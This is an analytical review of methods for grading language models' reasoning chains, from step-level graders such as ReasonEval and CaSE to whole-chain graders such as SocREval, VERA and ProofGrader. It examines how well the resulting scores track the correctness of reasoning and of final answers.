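To grade a reasoning chain, the grader has to find any wrong steps, decide how much they matter and combine its judgements of separate steps into a score for the chain. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a ten-step example in which a model plans a Python function to reset logging, the system that records a program's messages. Step 2 calls `logging.shutdown()`, and later steps remove the old settings and restore the defaults. According to Python's documentation, a program should call `logging.shutdown()` only when it exits and shouldn't use logging afterwards, so the plan is wrong even though most of its steps are sensible.

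### Finding the wrong step

In some benchmarks, the grader only has to find the first wrong step. This avoids having to decide whether a later step is wrong if it follows correctly from a false one. *ProcessBench* (2024) takes this approach with 3,400 mathematics solutions, mostly to competition and Olympiad problems. The grader must name the earliest wrong step or confirm that there is none, as the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) explains. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also lists MR-Ben, a benchmark of reasoning errors in seven subjects, including code.

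Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, trained models to grade every step. Their method, ReasonEval, gives each step i a probability of being positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) or negative (wrong). Two scores follow:

$$\text{validity}_i=p_i^{\text{positive}}+p_i^{\text{neutral}},\qquad \text{redundancy}_i=p_i^{\text{neutral}}.$$

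A step with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a validity of 0.9 and a redundancy of 0.3. The chain gets the lowest validity and the highest redundancy among its steps. The training data were about 800,000 labels that people gave to steps in GPT-4's solutions.

Xia and colleagues tested the graders on 159 solutions that all reach the correct final answer, 83 of which contain a wrong step. GPT-4, prompted without special training, had a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) of 73 for detecting whether a solution contained an error, but only 61 for identifying which steps were wrong. The best ReasonEval model scored 80 and 78 on the same two tasks. Redundant steps were harder to detect, and no method scored above 62 on them, whether grading whole solutions or individual steps.

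*ProcessBench* reports the opposite ranking from Xia and colleagues, with trained step graders usually doing worse than prompted models. The difference is probably due to problem difficulty. Trained graders did worse on problems harder than those they were trained on, while Xia and colleagues took their training and test problems from the same collection.

### Judging one step at a time

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, treat a chain as an informal proof. Their method splits each step into claims and separates the conclusion from the premises. A small model trained to recognise entailment then estimates whether the premises support the conclusion, and whether the conclusion contradicts the problem or an earlier conclusion. A third measure, informativeness, is the increase in the log-probability of the answer $\hat a$ when step $s_i$ joins the earlier steps:

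$$\text{gain}_i=\log p(\hat a\mid s_1,\dots,s_i)-\log p(\hat a\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

If a step raises the probability of the model's answer $\hat a$ from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. But $\hat a$ may be incorrect, so a step that makes a wrong answer more probable can still count as informative. On each measure, the chain gets the score of its worst step.

Prasad and colleagues evaluate their grader, ReCEval, with Somers' D. This takes all pairs of reasoning chains with different labels and subtracts the share that the grader orders wrongly from the share it orders correctly. For right/wrong labels, it equals 2·AUROC − 1. ReCEval reached 0.89 in detecting invented statements that a program had inserted into science explanations, but only 0.36 for overall quality and 0.32 for arithmetic errors on language models' solutions to school maths problems. These figures are optimistic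 because they come from whichever variant of ReCEval did best on each type of error.

How a chain is divided into steps also affects how well the scores track errors. For one type of inserted error, a swap, Somers' D was 0.38 when each sentence counted as a step, 0.28 when each claim did, and 0.13 when the whole chain counted as one step.

A grader that sees the whole chain may accept an unjustified early step because the ending looks right. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) therefore use a method called CaSE, which shows the grader only the question and the steps up to the one it is judging. The grader judges whether each step is relevant to the problem and coherent with the earlier steps, and they also tested the method on correctness. With GPT-4o on competition problems, agreement with human labels of correctness rose from 82% when the grader saw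 the whole chain to 92% with CaSE. Macro F1, which gives equal weight to correct steps and the rarer wrong ones, rose only from 0.80 to 0.82. Agreement on relevance and coherence hardly changed.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grade steps against a checklist written for each problem. GPT-5 solves the problem several times, compares its right and wrong solutions, and lists up to eight items: steps a solution should contain, pitfalls, optional insights and the correct answer. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, decides whether each item applies to a new solution and which step it concerns. The expected steps share 0.8 points, the insights share 1 point and the pitfalls share a penalty of 1 point. With four expected steps and two pitfalls, a step in the solution earns 0.2 for matching an expected step and loses 0.5 for containing a pitfall. Xie and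 colleagues use these points as training rewards for individual steps and don't combine them into one score for the chain.

Xie and colleagues call the method SRaR, and they checked its grader against two of the paper's authors on 664 checklist items from 100 maths solutions. The grader and the people agreed on whether an item applied in 89.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76. When both named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. If these two rates are independent, they agree on both the verdict and the step for about 72% of items. Randomness in the grader explains little of the disagreement over steps, since it named the same step 99.7% of the time when it graded a solution repeatedly. Some items may not belong to a single step. Agreement between the two people would help show whether this is so, but Xie and colleagues don't report it.

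### Minimum, mean and product

Suppose a grader scores each step of a ten-step chain from 0 to 1. It normally gives a sound step 0.95 and a fatal error 0.10. The table shows three ways to combine the scores.

| Chain | Step scores | Minimum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | ten at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| One fatal error, detected | nine at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
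| Sound, one step misjudged | nine at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Sound, cautious grader | ten at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Averaging the step scores hides the fatal error. With a cut-off of 0.5, all four chains pass, and the faulty chain ranks above the sound one whose steps all scored 0.80. A higher cut-off helps only if it rises with the length of the chain, because when steps are scored 0 or 1, a single error leaves a mean of 0.90 in a chain of ten steps and 0.95 in a chain of 20.

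Using the lowest step score as the chain's score reflects an error in any step, but a sound chain can then score low because the grader misjudged one step. Multiplying the step scores has the same weakness, and it also penalises long chains and cautious grading. For example, a sound chain of 20 steps, each scored 0.95, gets a product of 0.36.

If a grader wrongly rejects each sound step with probability ε, independently of the others, a rule that requires every step to pass will reject a sound chain of n steps with probability

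$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If a grader has a 5% chance of misjudging each step, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misjudges at least one step is 40% in a ten-step chain and 60% in an 18-step chain. A grader that looks reliable on single steps can therefore be unreliable on long chains.

The second and third chains in the table have the same step scores, so every rule gives them the same overall score. No rule can reveal an error that the grader missed, either. CaSE rated all ten steps of the logging plan as correct, relevant and coherent, so the plan gets full marks under all three rules.

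### Answering first, then grading the whole chain

A grader can avoid the problem of combining scores by marking the chain as a whole, as ICE-Score does with programs. *SocREval* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) has GPT-4 write its own answer to the question, analyse the chain in light of that answer and then give one score from 1 to 5. On four sets of chains by versions of GPT-3, this method raised the average Somers' D with human ratings from 0.40 for a plain request to 0.58, at just over twice the cost.

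The two additions helped on different tasks. Writing its own answer raised GPT-4's result on school maths from 0.57 to 0.74 but barely changed its result on questions about a paragraph (0.42 to 0.43). Writing an analysis first raised its result from 0.24 to 0.58 on e-SNLI, where the chain explains whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 was much stronger than the models it graded, and its own answer is less useful as a standard when GPT-4 is likely to make the same mistake as the chain.

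### Reasoning about code

Researchers developed these methods mostly on mathematics and general questions. Li and colleagues tested ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE on coding tasks with CodeRQ-Bench, a set of 732 reasoning chains that humans labelled as correct or incorrect. The chains cover writing functions (CoderEval), resolving issues in real codebases (SWE-bench), summarising code (ClassEval) and detecting bugs (DebugBench).

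The labels vary in quality. Three experts labelled each of the 391 chains on summaries and bugs, all written by GPT-4o, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.91 and 0.95. The other 341 chains, written by DeepSeek-R1, come from *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In that study, experienced developers examined a sample of 262 chains whose programs had failed, and four students labelled the other 551 failures. The annotators could see the reference solution and the error messages, which may have biased their labels towards the test results.

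For CoderEval, Li and colleagues print identical results whether they compare the scores with the reasoning labels or with the correctness of the final code. Unless they copied the wrong rows, the reasoning labels repeat the test results. But Zhang and colleagues found that 18.5% of programs with correct reasoning were faulty, so the reasoning labels and test results should differ.

The table gives AUROC for the three methods and three others. In the debate method, one model attacks the chain, another defends it and a third decides. AutoRace first derives a list of typical errors from examples of bad reasoning.

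| Grader | CoderEval | SWE-bench | ClassEval | DebugBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCEval | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| SocREval | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| CaSE | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Debate | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Plain request for a score | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AutoRace | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Sound / flawed chains | 70 / 160 | 21 / 90 | 112 / 27 | 153 / 99 |

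Of the 24 results, 15 lie between 0.45 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. ReCEval uses small, older models, and the other methods used GPT-4, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o-mini. Current models might do considerably better with the same prompts.

### Five causes of wrong verdicts

Li and colleagues then collected the 1,069 cases in which ReCEval, SocREval or CaSE scored a flawed chain in the upper half of its scale (709 cases) or a sound chain in the lower half (360 cases). Assuming all three methods graded all 732 chains, they were wrong 49% of the time. They accepted 63% of the flawed chains and 66% of the sound ones, so a method's acceptance of a chain was almost no evidence that the chain was sound.

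Li and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write an explanation for each wrong verdict and to group the explanations into five causes. A case can have more than one cause.

| Cause | Methods affected | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting claims without outside evidence | all three | 85% | 15% |
| Not noticing that the task is ambiguous | all three | 77% | 23% |
| Combining step scores badly | ReCEval, CaSE | 25% | 75% |
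| Using its own answer as the standard | SocREval | 97% | 3% |
| Misreading statements about code | ReCEval | 9% | 91% |

The logging plan is an example of missing evidence. Nothing in the chain contradicts the use of `logging.shutdown()`, so judging it requires knowing or looking up what the function is for. SocREval gave the plan 4 out of 5.

SocREval's step of answering the task before grading the chain also caused errors. One task asked for a list of "silenced" arguments without explaining the term, and the chain relied on the assumption that it meant arguments set to `False`. SocREval's own answer relied on the same assumption, and it gave the chain 5 out of 5.

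ReCEval made the opposite mistake and gave a low score, 0.21, to a correct four-step plan for turning a version number such as "3.11" into a tuple of integers. Its entailment model was trained on ordinary prose and handled instructions such as "split" and "convert" badly.

The bad combinations were mostly false alarms, as expected when a single step can decide a chain's score. CaSE gave one bug-detection chain 1 out of 3, although 16 of its 18 steps passed every check and the other two were only section headings. Li and colleagues say CaSE averages over steps, but an average could not be that low. The score fits Do and colleagues' rule for whole solutions, under which a chain passes on relevance or coherence only if every step does.

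People reviewed 65 of GPT-5.2's explanations and judged 61 valid. However, GPT-5.2 was explaining known failures, with information about how each method worked and the direction of its error. Removing a cause given in an explanation would not necessarily correct the verdict.

### VERA: looking things up and penalising false certainty

Li and colleagues designed their own grader, VERA, around these causes. It calls GPT-4o-mini twice and gives the whole chain one score. In the first call, the model can search the web to check technical claims, and it then rates the reasoning from 1 to 10. VERA rescales this rating r to

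$$p=\frac{r-1}{9}.$$

In the second call, the model estimates how ambiguous the task is (a) and how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity (h), both from 0 to 1. If a is at least 0.4, VERA adds a correction that is never positive:

$$\delta=a\cdot\min(2h-1,\,0),\qquad \text{score}=\max(p+\delta,\,0).$$

Reasoning that handles ambiguity well (h of 0.5 or more) gets no bonus. One task was to write code that sets certain options in the statistics language R. The task didn't name the options, and the chain used made-up ones. VERA's first rating was 6, so p = 0.556. With a = 0.5 and h = 0.2, the correction is −0.30 and the score is 0.256. Li and colleagues print 0.466, which doesn't follow from their formula, but both scores are in the lower half of the scale.

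The next table compares the AUROC of VERA, the best of the six earlier graders on each dataset, and versions of VERA that each lack one component.

| Grader | CoderEval | SWE-bench | ClassEval | DebugBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier grader | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| VERA without evidence checks | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| VERA without the ambiguity penalty | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
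| VERA | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

VERA has the highest AUROC on all four datasets, by 0.04 to 0.12. The improvement of "up to 0.26" that Li and colleagues highlight is over the weakest earlier grader. On SWE-bench, which has only 21 sound chains, the 95% interval for VERA's AUROC is roughly 0.50 to 0.78.

Removing the ambiguity penalty lowers the results by at most 0.03. The exact form of the penalty matters even less. Without the threshold of 0.4, the average over the four datasets falls from 0.689 to 0.686, and without the multiplication by a, it stays at 0.689. Li and colleagues chose the threshold on these same datasets, but this can't have inflated the results by much.

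The VERA paper calls the evidence checks the main source of VERA's advantage. This is clear on SWE-bench, where VERA without the checks does no better than guessing. Elsewhere, though, VERA without the checks keeps most of its improvement over a plain request to the same model. On bug detection, for example, the plain request gets 0.53, VERA without the checks 0.67 and the full version 0.72. The more detailed prompt probably accounts for much of this improvement. It describes each level of the scale, warns the model that most AI-written reasoning contains errors and tells it to expect mostly scores from 3 to 7. Such a warning can make the grader too harsh on a set like ClassEval, where 81% of the chains are sound. AUROC would not reveal this, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off score for calling a chain sound.

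Web search may also help by turning up the actual fix as well as the documentation, because the SWE-bench tasks are real issues from public code repositories. Li and colleagues don't mention blocking pages that contain the fixes. Search might help less on a new task with no published solution.

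## Do scores for reasoning follow the final answer?

Expert labels for reasoning, such as those in CodeRQ-Bench, take a lot of time to produce, so many studies compare scores for reasoning with the final answer, which is much easier to check. This comparison is useful only to the extent that sound reasoning goes with right answers, and the two can be weakly related. Suppose a model's answers to 100 problems fall into four cases.

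| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 50 | 10 |
| Flawed reasoning | 20 | 20 |

A perfect judge of reasoning would accept the 60 sound chains and reject the other 40. Its verdicts would still have a correlation of only 0.36 with the final answers, and an AUROC of 0.69. Let p be the share of chains that are sound and q the share of answers that are right. If sound chains reach the right answer with probability h and flawed chains with probability g, the correlation between soundness (R) and a right answer (A) is

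$$r_{RA}=(h-g)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

Here h is 0.83 and g is 0.50. The correlation falls if more flawed chains reach the right answer, or if more sound chains miss it.

### How flawed reasoning reaches the right answer

Two errors can cancel and leave the right answer, as when a solution multiplies by 60 where it should divide and later divides by 60 where it should multiply. A false rule can also happen to work. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but striking out the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, notes that a response that misstates a rule but computes the right answer passes all of its automatic checks, so only a reader can catch the misstatement.

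Luck matters more when there are few possible answers. On a yes/no question, a model that reasons badly is still right about half the time, and more often if it favours the more common answer. A model may also get the answer right by remembering it from its training data.

Estimates of how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning vary widely. In *EngTrace*, an automatic check found arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of the correct answers of five strong models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers of three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two papers tested different models and also defined flaws differently. The *EngTrace* check counts only slips in the displayed arithmetic, while the second paper counts any reasoning chain that scores below 0.8 on its own scale, so a different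 cut-off would change the second paper's result.

Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest rate in the second paper, 69%, though the paper describes it as relatively strong. The paper suggests that Qwen's wordier chains leave more room for errors. Longer chains would also give a scorer more chances to flag an error where there is none, so scoring mistakes may account for part of the figure.

Programs make some of these shortcuts easier to see. In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) examined Python programs that five models wrote to solve maths problems. Some programs used a library function for a relevant concept, such as the greatest common divisor. Others tried every possible value until one fitted (brute force), or returned a number without calculating it ("no logic"). The table shows the percentage of programs of each kind that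 gave the right answer. ASDiv has grade-school problems, and MATH500 has harder ones, up to competition level.

| Model | ASDiv, library function | ASDiv, brute force | ASDiv, no logic | MATH500, library function | MATH500, brute force | MATH500, no logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91 | 78 | 86 | 57 | 49 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 68 | 64 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 49 | 60 | 63 |
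| StarCoder2 15B | 48 | 48 | 62 | 10 | 25 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 54 | 58 | – | – | – |

For the two weakest models, programs that did no calculation were right more often than programs that called a suitable-looking function. Al-Khalili and colleagues read 20 of these models' library-function programs and found that 18 used the wrong concept. On ASDiv, 26% of Llama's programs and 20% of GPT-4's used brute force, and for each model roughly 14% of all programs reached the right answer by brute force. On MATH500, the share of programs using brute force or no logic doubled for all three models tested, while the share using library functions halved.

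A model may skip the calculation mainly on problems it can already answer correctly, so these figures don't show that skipping it works better. The 100% figures for Qwen are based on few programs. The "no logic" label is sometimes too harsh, because GPT-4o-mini often wrote its working in comments, which the classification ignored.

It is also debatable whether brute force counts as flawed reasoning. A program that checks every value in a finite range and finds the only one that fits has solved the problem. The argument is valid even if the program's author doesn't understand the mathematics or the method is useless for larger numbers. A grader asked about correctness should accept such a program, while one asked about mathematical insight should mark it down. If their scores were compared with whether the final answer is correct, the second grader would look worse even if both graded perfectly.

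Al-Khalili and colleagues tested whether a language model could recognise these styles. OpenAI's o3-mini sorted 73% of the programs correctly into six classes, while a small decision tree sorted 81% correctly using only simple structural counts, such as the numbers of function calls, imports and unused variables. The comparison favours the tree, which was trained on 210 labelled programs, while o3-mini was given only descriptions of the classes. The gap is also only about seven programs out of about 90 in the test. The language model's errors are more informative than the gap. It identified only 37% of the "no logic" programs. It often missed them because it counted copying the question's numbers into variables as part of the solution, a mistake that would lead a grader to credit reasoning that isn't there.

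### How sound reasoning ends in a wrong answer

A chain of reasoning can have nine good steps and then a calculation error, such as 7 × 8 = 54. *EngTrace* found that most wrong answers on its problems came from errors like this. Whether a grader should reject such a chain depends on what the score is meant to measure.

Some wrong answers have little to do with reasoning. The five strong models in *EngTrace* lost only 231 points over 11,250 responses, 71 of them on responses with no readable final answer. Among 20 failed programs that Al-Khalili and colleagues read closely, one failed only because the reference answer was wrong. In eight others, the model had calculated an intermediate value itself instead of in code and written down the wrong number.

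With code, a sound plan can also lead to a faulty program, as in some of the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined.

### Sixteen models using tools

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known correlation between scores for reasoning and scores for the final answer, r = 0.63 (p = 0.0084). Its benchmark has 485 tasks that require several tool calls in sequence, such as a web search followed by a calculation. The correlation treats each model as one data point, and with only 16 models the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.20 to 0.86.

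The "step-wise" score in this correlation measures how well a model judges another model's steps, not the quality of its own steps. An older model, FireFunction-V1, had attempted the tasks, and people had corrected its faulty steps. Each of the 16 models then saw a faulty step and its correction, in both orders, and had to pick the better one, with half credit for ties. The correlation shows that models that are better at this judging also tend to solve more tasks.

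The link depends heavily on the weakest and strongest models. The correlation falls to 0.50 without Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest, and to 0.38 when o1-preview, the strongest, is also removed. GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2 both solved about 46% of the tasks, but GPT-4 picked the better step 60% of the time and Mistral 73%. Llama 3.1 70B picked the better step 71% of the time but solved only 36% of the tasks. Nath and colleagues note that the Llama models sometimes called tools in the wrong format or stopped early, which lowers final accuracy but shows little about their judgement.

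Nath and colleagues also trained a grader for single steps and used it to choose among 30 attempts at each task. Choosing the attempt with the highest-scoring step gave the right answer on 60% of the tasks, compared with 26% when choosing by the average step score and 24% when choosing by the lowest. An agent that makes a bad search can notice and try again, but the lowest score still counts that search against the attempt. The highest-scoring steps also tended to come late in an attempt, so choosing by the highest score may work partly because it favors attempts in which the agent got close to an answer.

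### ICE-Score on programs that solve maths problems

The strongest answer-by-answer result comes from *Towards Better Understanding of Program-of-Thought Reasoning in Cross-Lingual and Multilingual Environments* (Payoungkhamdee, Tuchinda and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small Llama models to solve grade-school maths problems in ten languages by writing Python programs. An interpreter ran each program to get the final answer, and a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, graded the program from 0 to 4 using ICE-Score's correctness criterion. For models trained only on English problems, the scores were distributed as follows, in percent.

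| Final answer | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 87.3 |
| Wrong | 75.2 | 14.2 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

If only a score of 4 counts as correct, the false rejection rate is about 13% and the false acceptance rate is 1.5%. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues report a pooled AUROC of 0.94 for these models and 0.96 for models trained on several languages. In Zhuo's experiment with GPT-3.5, however, ICE-Score did only slightly better than word matching.

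Several things made the task easier. The interpreter does the arithmetic, so a sound program can't end in a calculation error, and h in the formula is close to 1. The answers are numbers, so a flawed program seldom produces the right one by chance, and g is low. The grader, Llama 3.1 405B, was also far stronger than the models it graded. Given two worked examples, it wrote programs that solved 94.5% of the English training problems.

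Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also compared average scores with accuracy and found Spearman correlations of 0.91 for the English-only models and 0.76 for the others. They call this a system-level comparison, but each data point is one system in one language. Some of the agreement therefore reflects how much worse the models did in some languages. One English-only model solved 58% of the problems in English and 6% in Swahili, and its average score fell from 2.49 to 0.15. Averaging each system's results over all ten languages is closer to a leaderboard comparison, and these averages have a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with accuracy across the 16 systems trained on several languages. Accuracy ranged from 32% to 63%, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

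The scores were useful for choosing among answers. When Llama 2 7B, trained on English, wrote 40 programs per problem, the most common answer was correct 39.2% of the time, while the answer whose programs had the highest average ICE-Score was correct 56.6% of the time. But asking the 405B model to solve the problems directly would probably have worked better still, so the gain is little evidence of how well a model can grade problems it can't solve.

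### People scoring the reasoning

The weakest correlation comes from a small study of legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom of expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the Court found a violation. Across 60 rated answers, the correlation between the comprehensiveness of the assessment and the correctness of the prediction was 0.08 (p = 0.55).

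Three senior law students gave these scores by comparing each assessment with the Court's own and rating its four steps from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. Correct predictions averaged 4.27 and wrong ones 4.20. A prompt with an expert's step-by-step method raised the average score from 3.95 to 4.45, but accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, which was one fewer correct prediction.

The data are too weak to support Raina and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning quality carries essentially no signal about whether a prediction is right. The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a model that always predicts a violation is right 77% of the time. Suppose half of GPT-5.4's assessments were sound and always led to the right prediction, while the others led to the right prediction 77% of the time. Even if the raters recognised sound reasoning perfectly, the correlation between their ratings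 and correct predictions would be just 0.36.

The raters were also far from perfect. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.09 for their comprehensiveness scores. Raina and colleagues attribute this to scores bunched near the top of the scale, and point out that the raters were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Bunching explains the low alpha, but it also means that the scores contain little information about which assessments are better. Averaging three raters raises reliability from 0.09 to

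$$\frac{3\times0.09}{1+2\times0.09}\approx0.23,$$

and the square root of this, 0.48, is roughly the highest correlation that such an average can have with anything else. The ceiling may be somewhat higher if averaging over the four steps removes more noise. With both limits, a perfect link between sound reasoning and correct predictions would show up as a correlation of about 0.36 × 0.48, or 0.17. The 95% interval for the observed 0.08 runs from −0.18 to 0.33, and it should be wider still, because several of the 60 answers concern the same case.

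*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) had more data and more consistent raters. Six models wrote reasoning and programs for 100 practical Python tasks, and 21 graduate students rated the reasoning, three for each task. The three raters' average score for completeness, meaning the share of the task's requirements that the reasoning covers, had a reliability of 0.86. Even so, the Spearman correlation between completeness and passing the tests was only 0.22 on the 14 hard tasks and 0.10 on the other 86. Xue and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more on hard tasks, but there were only 84 chains of reasoning for those tasks, so the difference between the correlations may be due to chance.

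Noisy rating is a weaker explanation for these low figures than it was in the court study. They more likely arise because completeness measures only part of what a program needs. A plan can mention every requirement and still lead to code that gets one wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking covered 99.4% of the requirements on average but passed only 42% of the standard tasks and 29% of the hard ones. Most other models also had completeness scores near the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate with the test results.

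Across the six models, average completeness and overall pass rate have a rank correlation of 0.60. This is much higher than the correlations for single answers, as expected with averaging, but six models are too few to establish it.

### A poor grader or a different quantity?

A low correlation between a grader's scores and the final answers has two possible explanations. The grader may be bad at judging reasoning, or it may judge reasoning well in a setting where reasoning and answers often diverge. Let S be the grader's score. If the grader's errors don't depend on the final answer once the soundness of the reasoning is fixed, the correlations multiply:

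$$r_{SA}=r_{SR}\,r_{RA}.$$

A correlation of 0.18 between reasoning scores and final answers could come from a mediocre grader ($r_{SR}$ = 0.5) and a moderate link between reasoning and answers ($r_{RA}$ = 0.36), or just as easily from an excellent grader (0.9) and a weak link (0.2). We can't tell which from that correlation alone.

Expert labels for the reasoning can, if they cover the same answers and the experts agree with each other. The table applies three imaginary graders to the 100 answers from the start of this section. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of chains that each grader accepts.

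| Grader | Sound, right | Sound, wrong | Flawed, right | Flawed, wrong | Correlation with answer | Correlation with soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges reasoning perfectly | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Judges reasoning poorly | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Checks only the answer | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |

Someone who validated these graders against final answers would choose the one that ignores the reasoning. Expert labels reveal the mistake when sound reasoning ends in a wrong answer or flawed reasoning ends in a right one. If a test set contains few such cases, researchers can't use it to distinguish graders that assess the reasoning from those that assess only the answer.

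In the court study, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the same assessments, and their comprehensiveness scores had Spearman correlations of 0.33, 0.24 and 0.16 with the average human score. The models agreed with each other much more (an alpha of 0.41) than the people did. Raina and colleagues describe the models as reliable but not valid, meaning that the models share a pattern that isn't human judgement. That may be right, but noise in the human scores limits the possible correlation to 0.48, and the highest correlation, 0.33, is about two thirds of that. Either a precise grader or a biased one could produce these figures, so the study doesn't settle which explanation is right.

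Xue and colleagues give clearer support for the second explanation, because consistent human raters did the scoring, not a language model. If people can reliably measure a quality of the reasoning and it still hardly predicts the result, a better grader of that quality wouldn't predict it either.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage added. The passage cut accuracy from 62% to 49%, but scores for explanation and coherence stayed about the same. The grader may have missed confusion it should have noticed. But an argument can be well explained and coherent even if it starts from the wrong fact, so the scores may have been accurate measures of something other than correctness.

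High correlations are easier to interpret because neither factor in the product can be larger than 1, so each must be at least as large as the result. ICE-Score's AUROC of 0.94 on maths programs therefore suggests that the grader is good and that program and answer are closely linked. This holds only if the grader didn't judge by the answer itself, which a model that can solve the problem may have done.

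### Proofs, where the answer settles little

In mathematical proofs, the final answer may be almost irrelevant. One problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of $a^n+b$ and $b^n+a$ is the same for all sufficiently large n. A model can guess the only such pair, a = b = 1, after trying a few small numbers, but nearly all the work is proving that no other pair exists. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to show that a correct final answer doesn't establish a valid proof. Many other proof problems have no final answer to check.

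Ma and colleagues had experts mark 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on a scale from 0 to 7. The best model got 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems, although such models do very well on problems with a checkable answer. The researchers then compared graders given different material. The table shows how many points too high each grader marked on average, so a negative number means it was too strict.

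| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, every grader scored too high, mostly on bad proofs. o3 overrated proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7. A reference solution, which includes the final answer where there is one, reduced this error only slightly for most graders. A marking scheme, which lists the points for each intermediate result, reduced it far more, partly because the experts had used the same scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme, its marks moved further from the experts'.

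The best version, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and combines five separate runs. Using the median of the five marks, its average error was 0.93 points. In a separate test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave the proofs ProofGrader picked an average mark of 4.14, against 2.48 for those picked when o3 only judged each proof correct or incorrect. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Most of the benefit comes from recognising partial progress, which a yes/no verdict leaves out.

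ProofGrader still scores some proofs too high and others too low. It sometimes rewards proofs that follow the structure of the marking scheme or use sophisticated methods, even though a central claim is false. It also sometimes marks down an otherwise correct proof for an early misstep.

### Do graders mark the reasoning by its answer?

If a grader has the right answer, it could give high marks to any chain of reasoning that reaches it. The scores would then follow final-answer accuracy closely and be a poor measure of the reasoning. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Do and colleagues' grader agreed better with human labels of correctness when the later steps of a chain were hidden, which is consistent with this effect. But hiding later steps also gives the grader less to read and a narrower task, and either could improve agreement.

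The people in the court study could have marked by the outcome, since they could see the Court's own assessment. They hardly did so, and their scores for correct and wrong predictions differed by only 0.07 points. This result doesn't carry over to language models, and it may not even carry over to people marking mathematics. A wrong answer in mathematics proves that the solution contains an error, but a wrong legal prediction may only mean that the Court had more information. In one case, the Court accepted that a restriction had a legal basis because the parties didn't dispute it. GPT-5.4 had not seen the parties' submissions and leaned towards the opposite conclusion.

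A first check is to compare the average scores of flawed chains that reach the right answer and flawed chains that reach a wrong one. A grader that ignores the answer should score both groups about the same. A gap suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because the flaws in chains that still reach the right answer may be milder.

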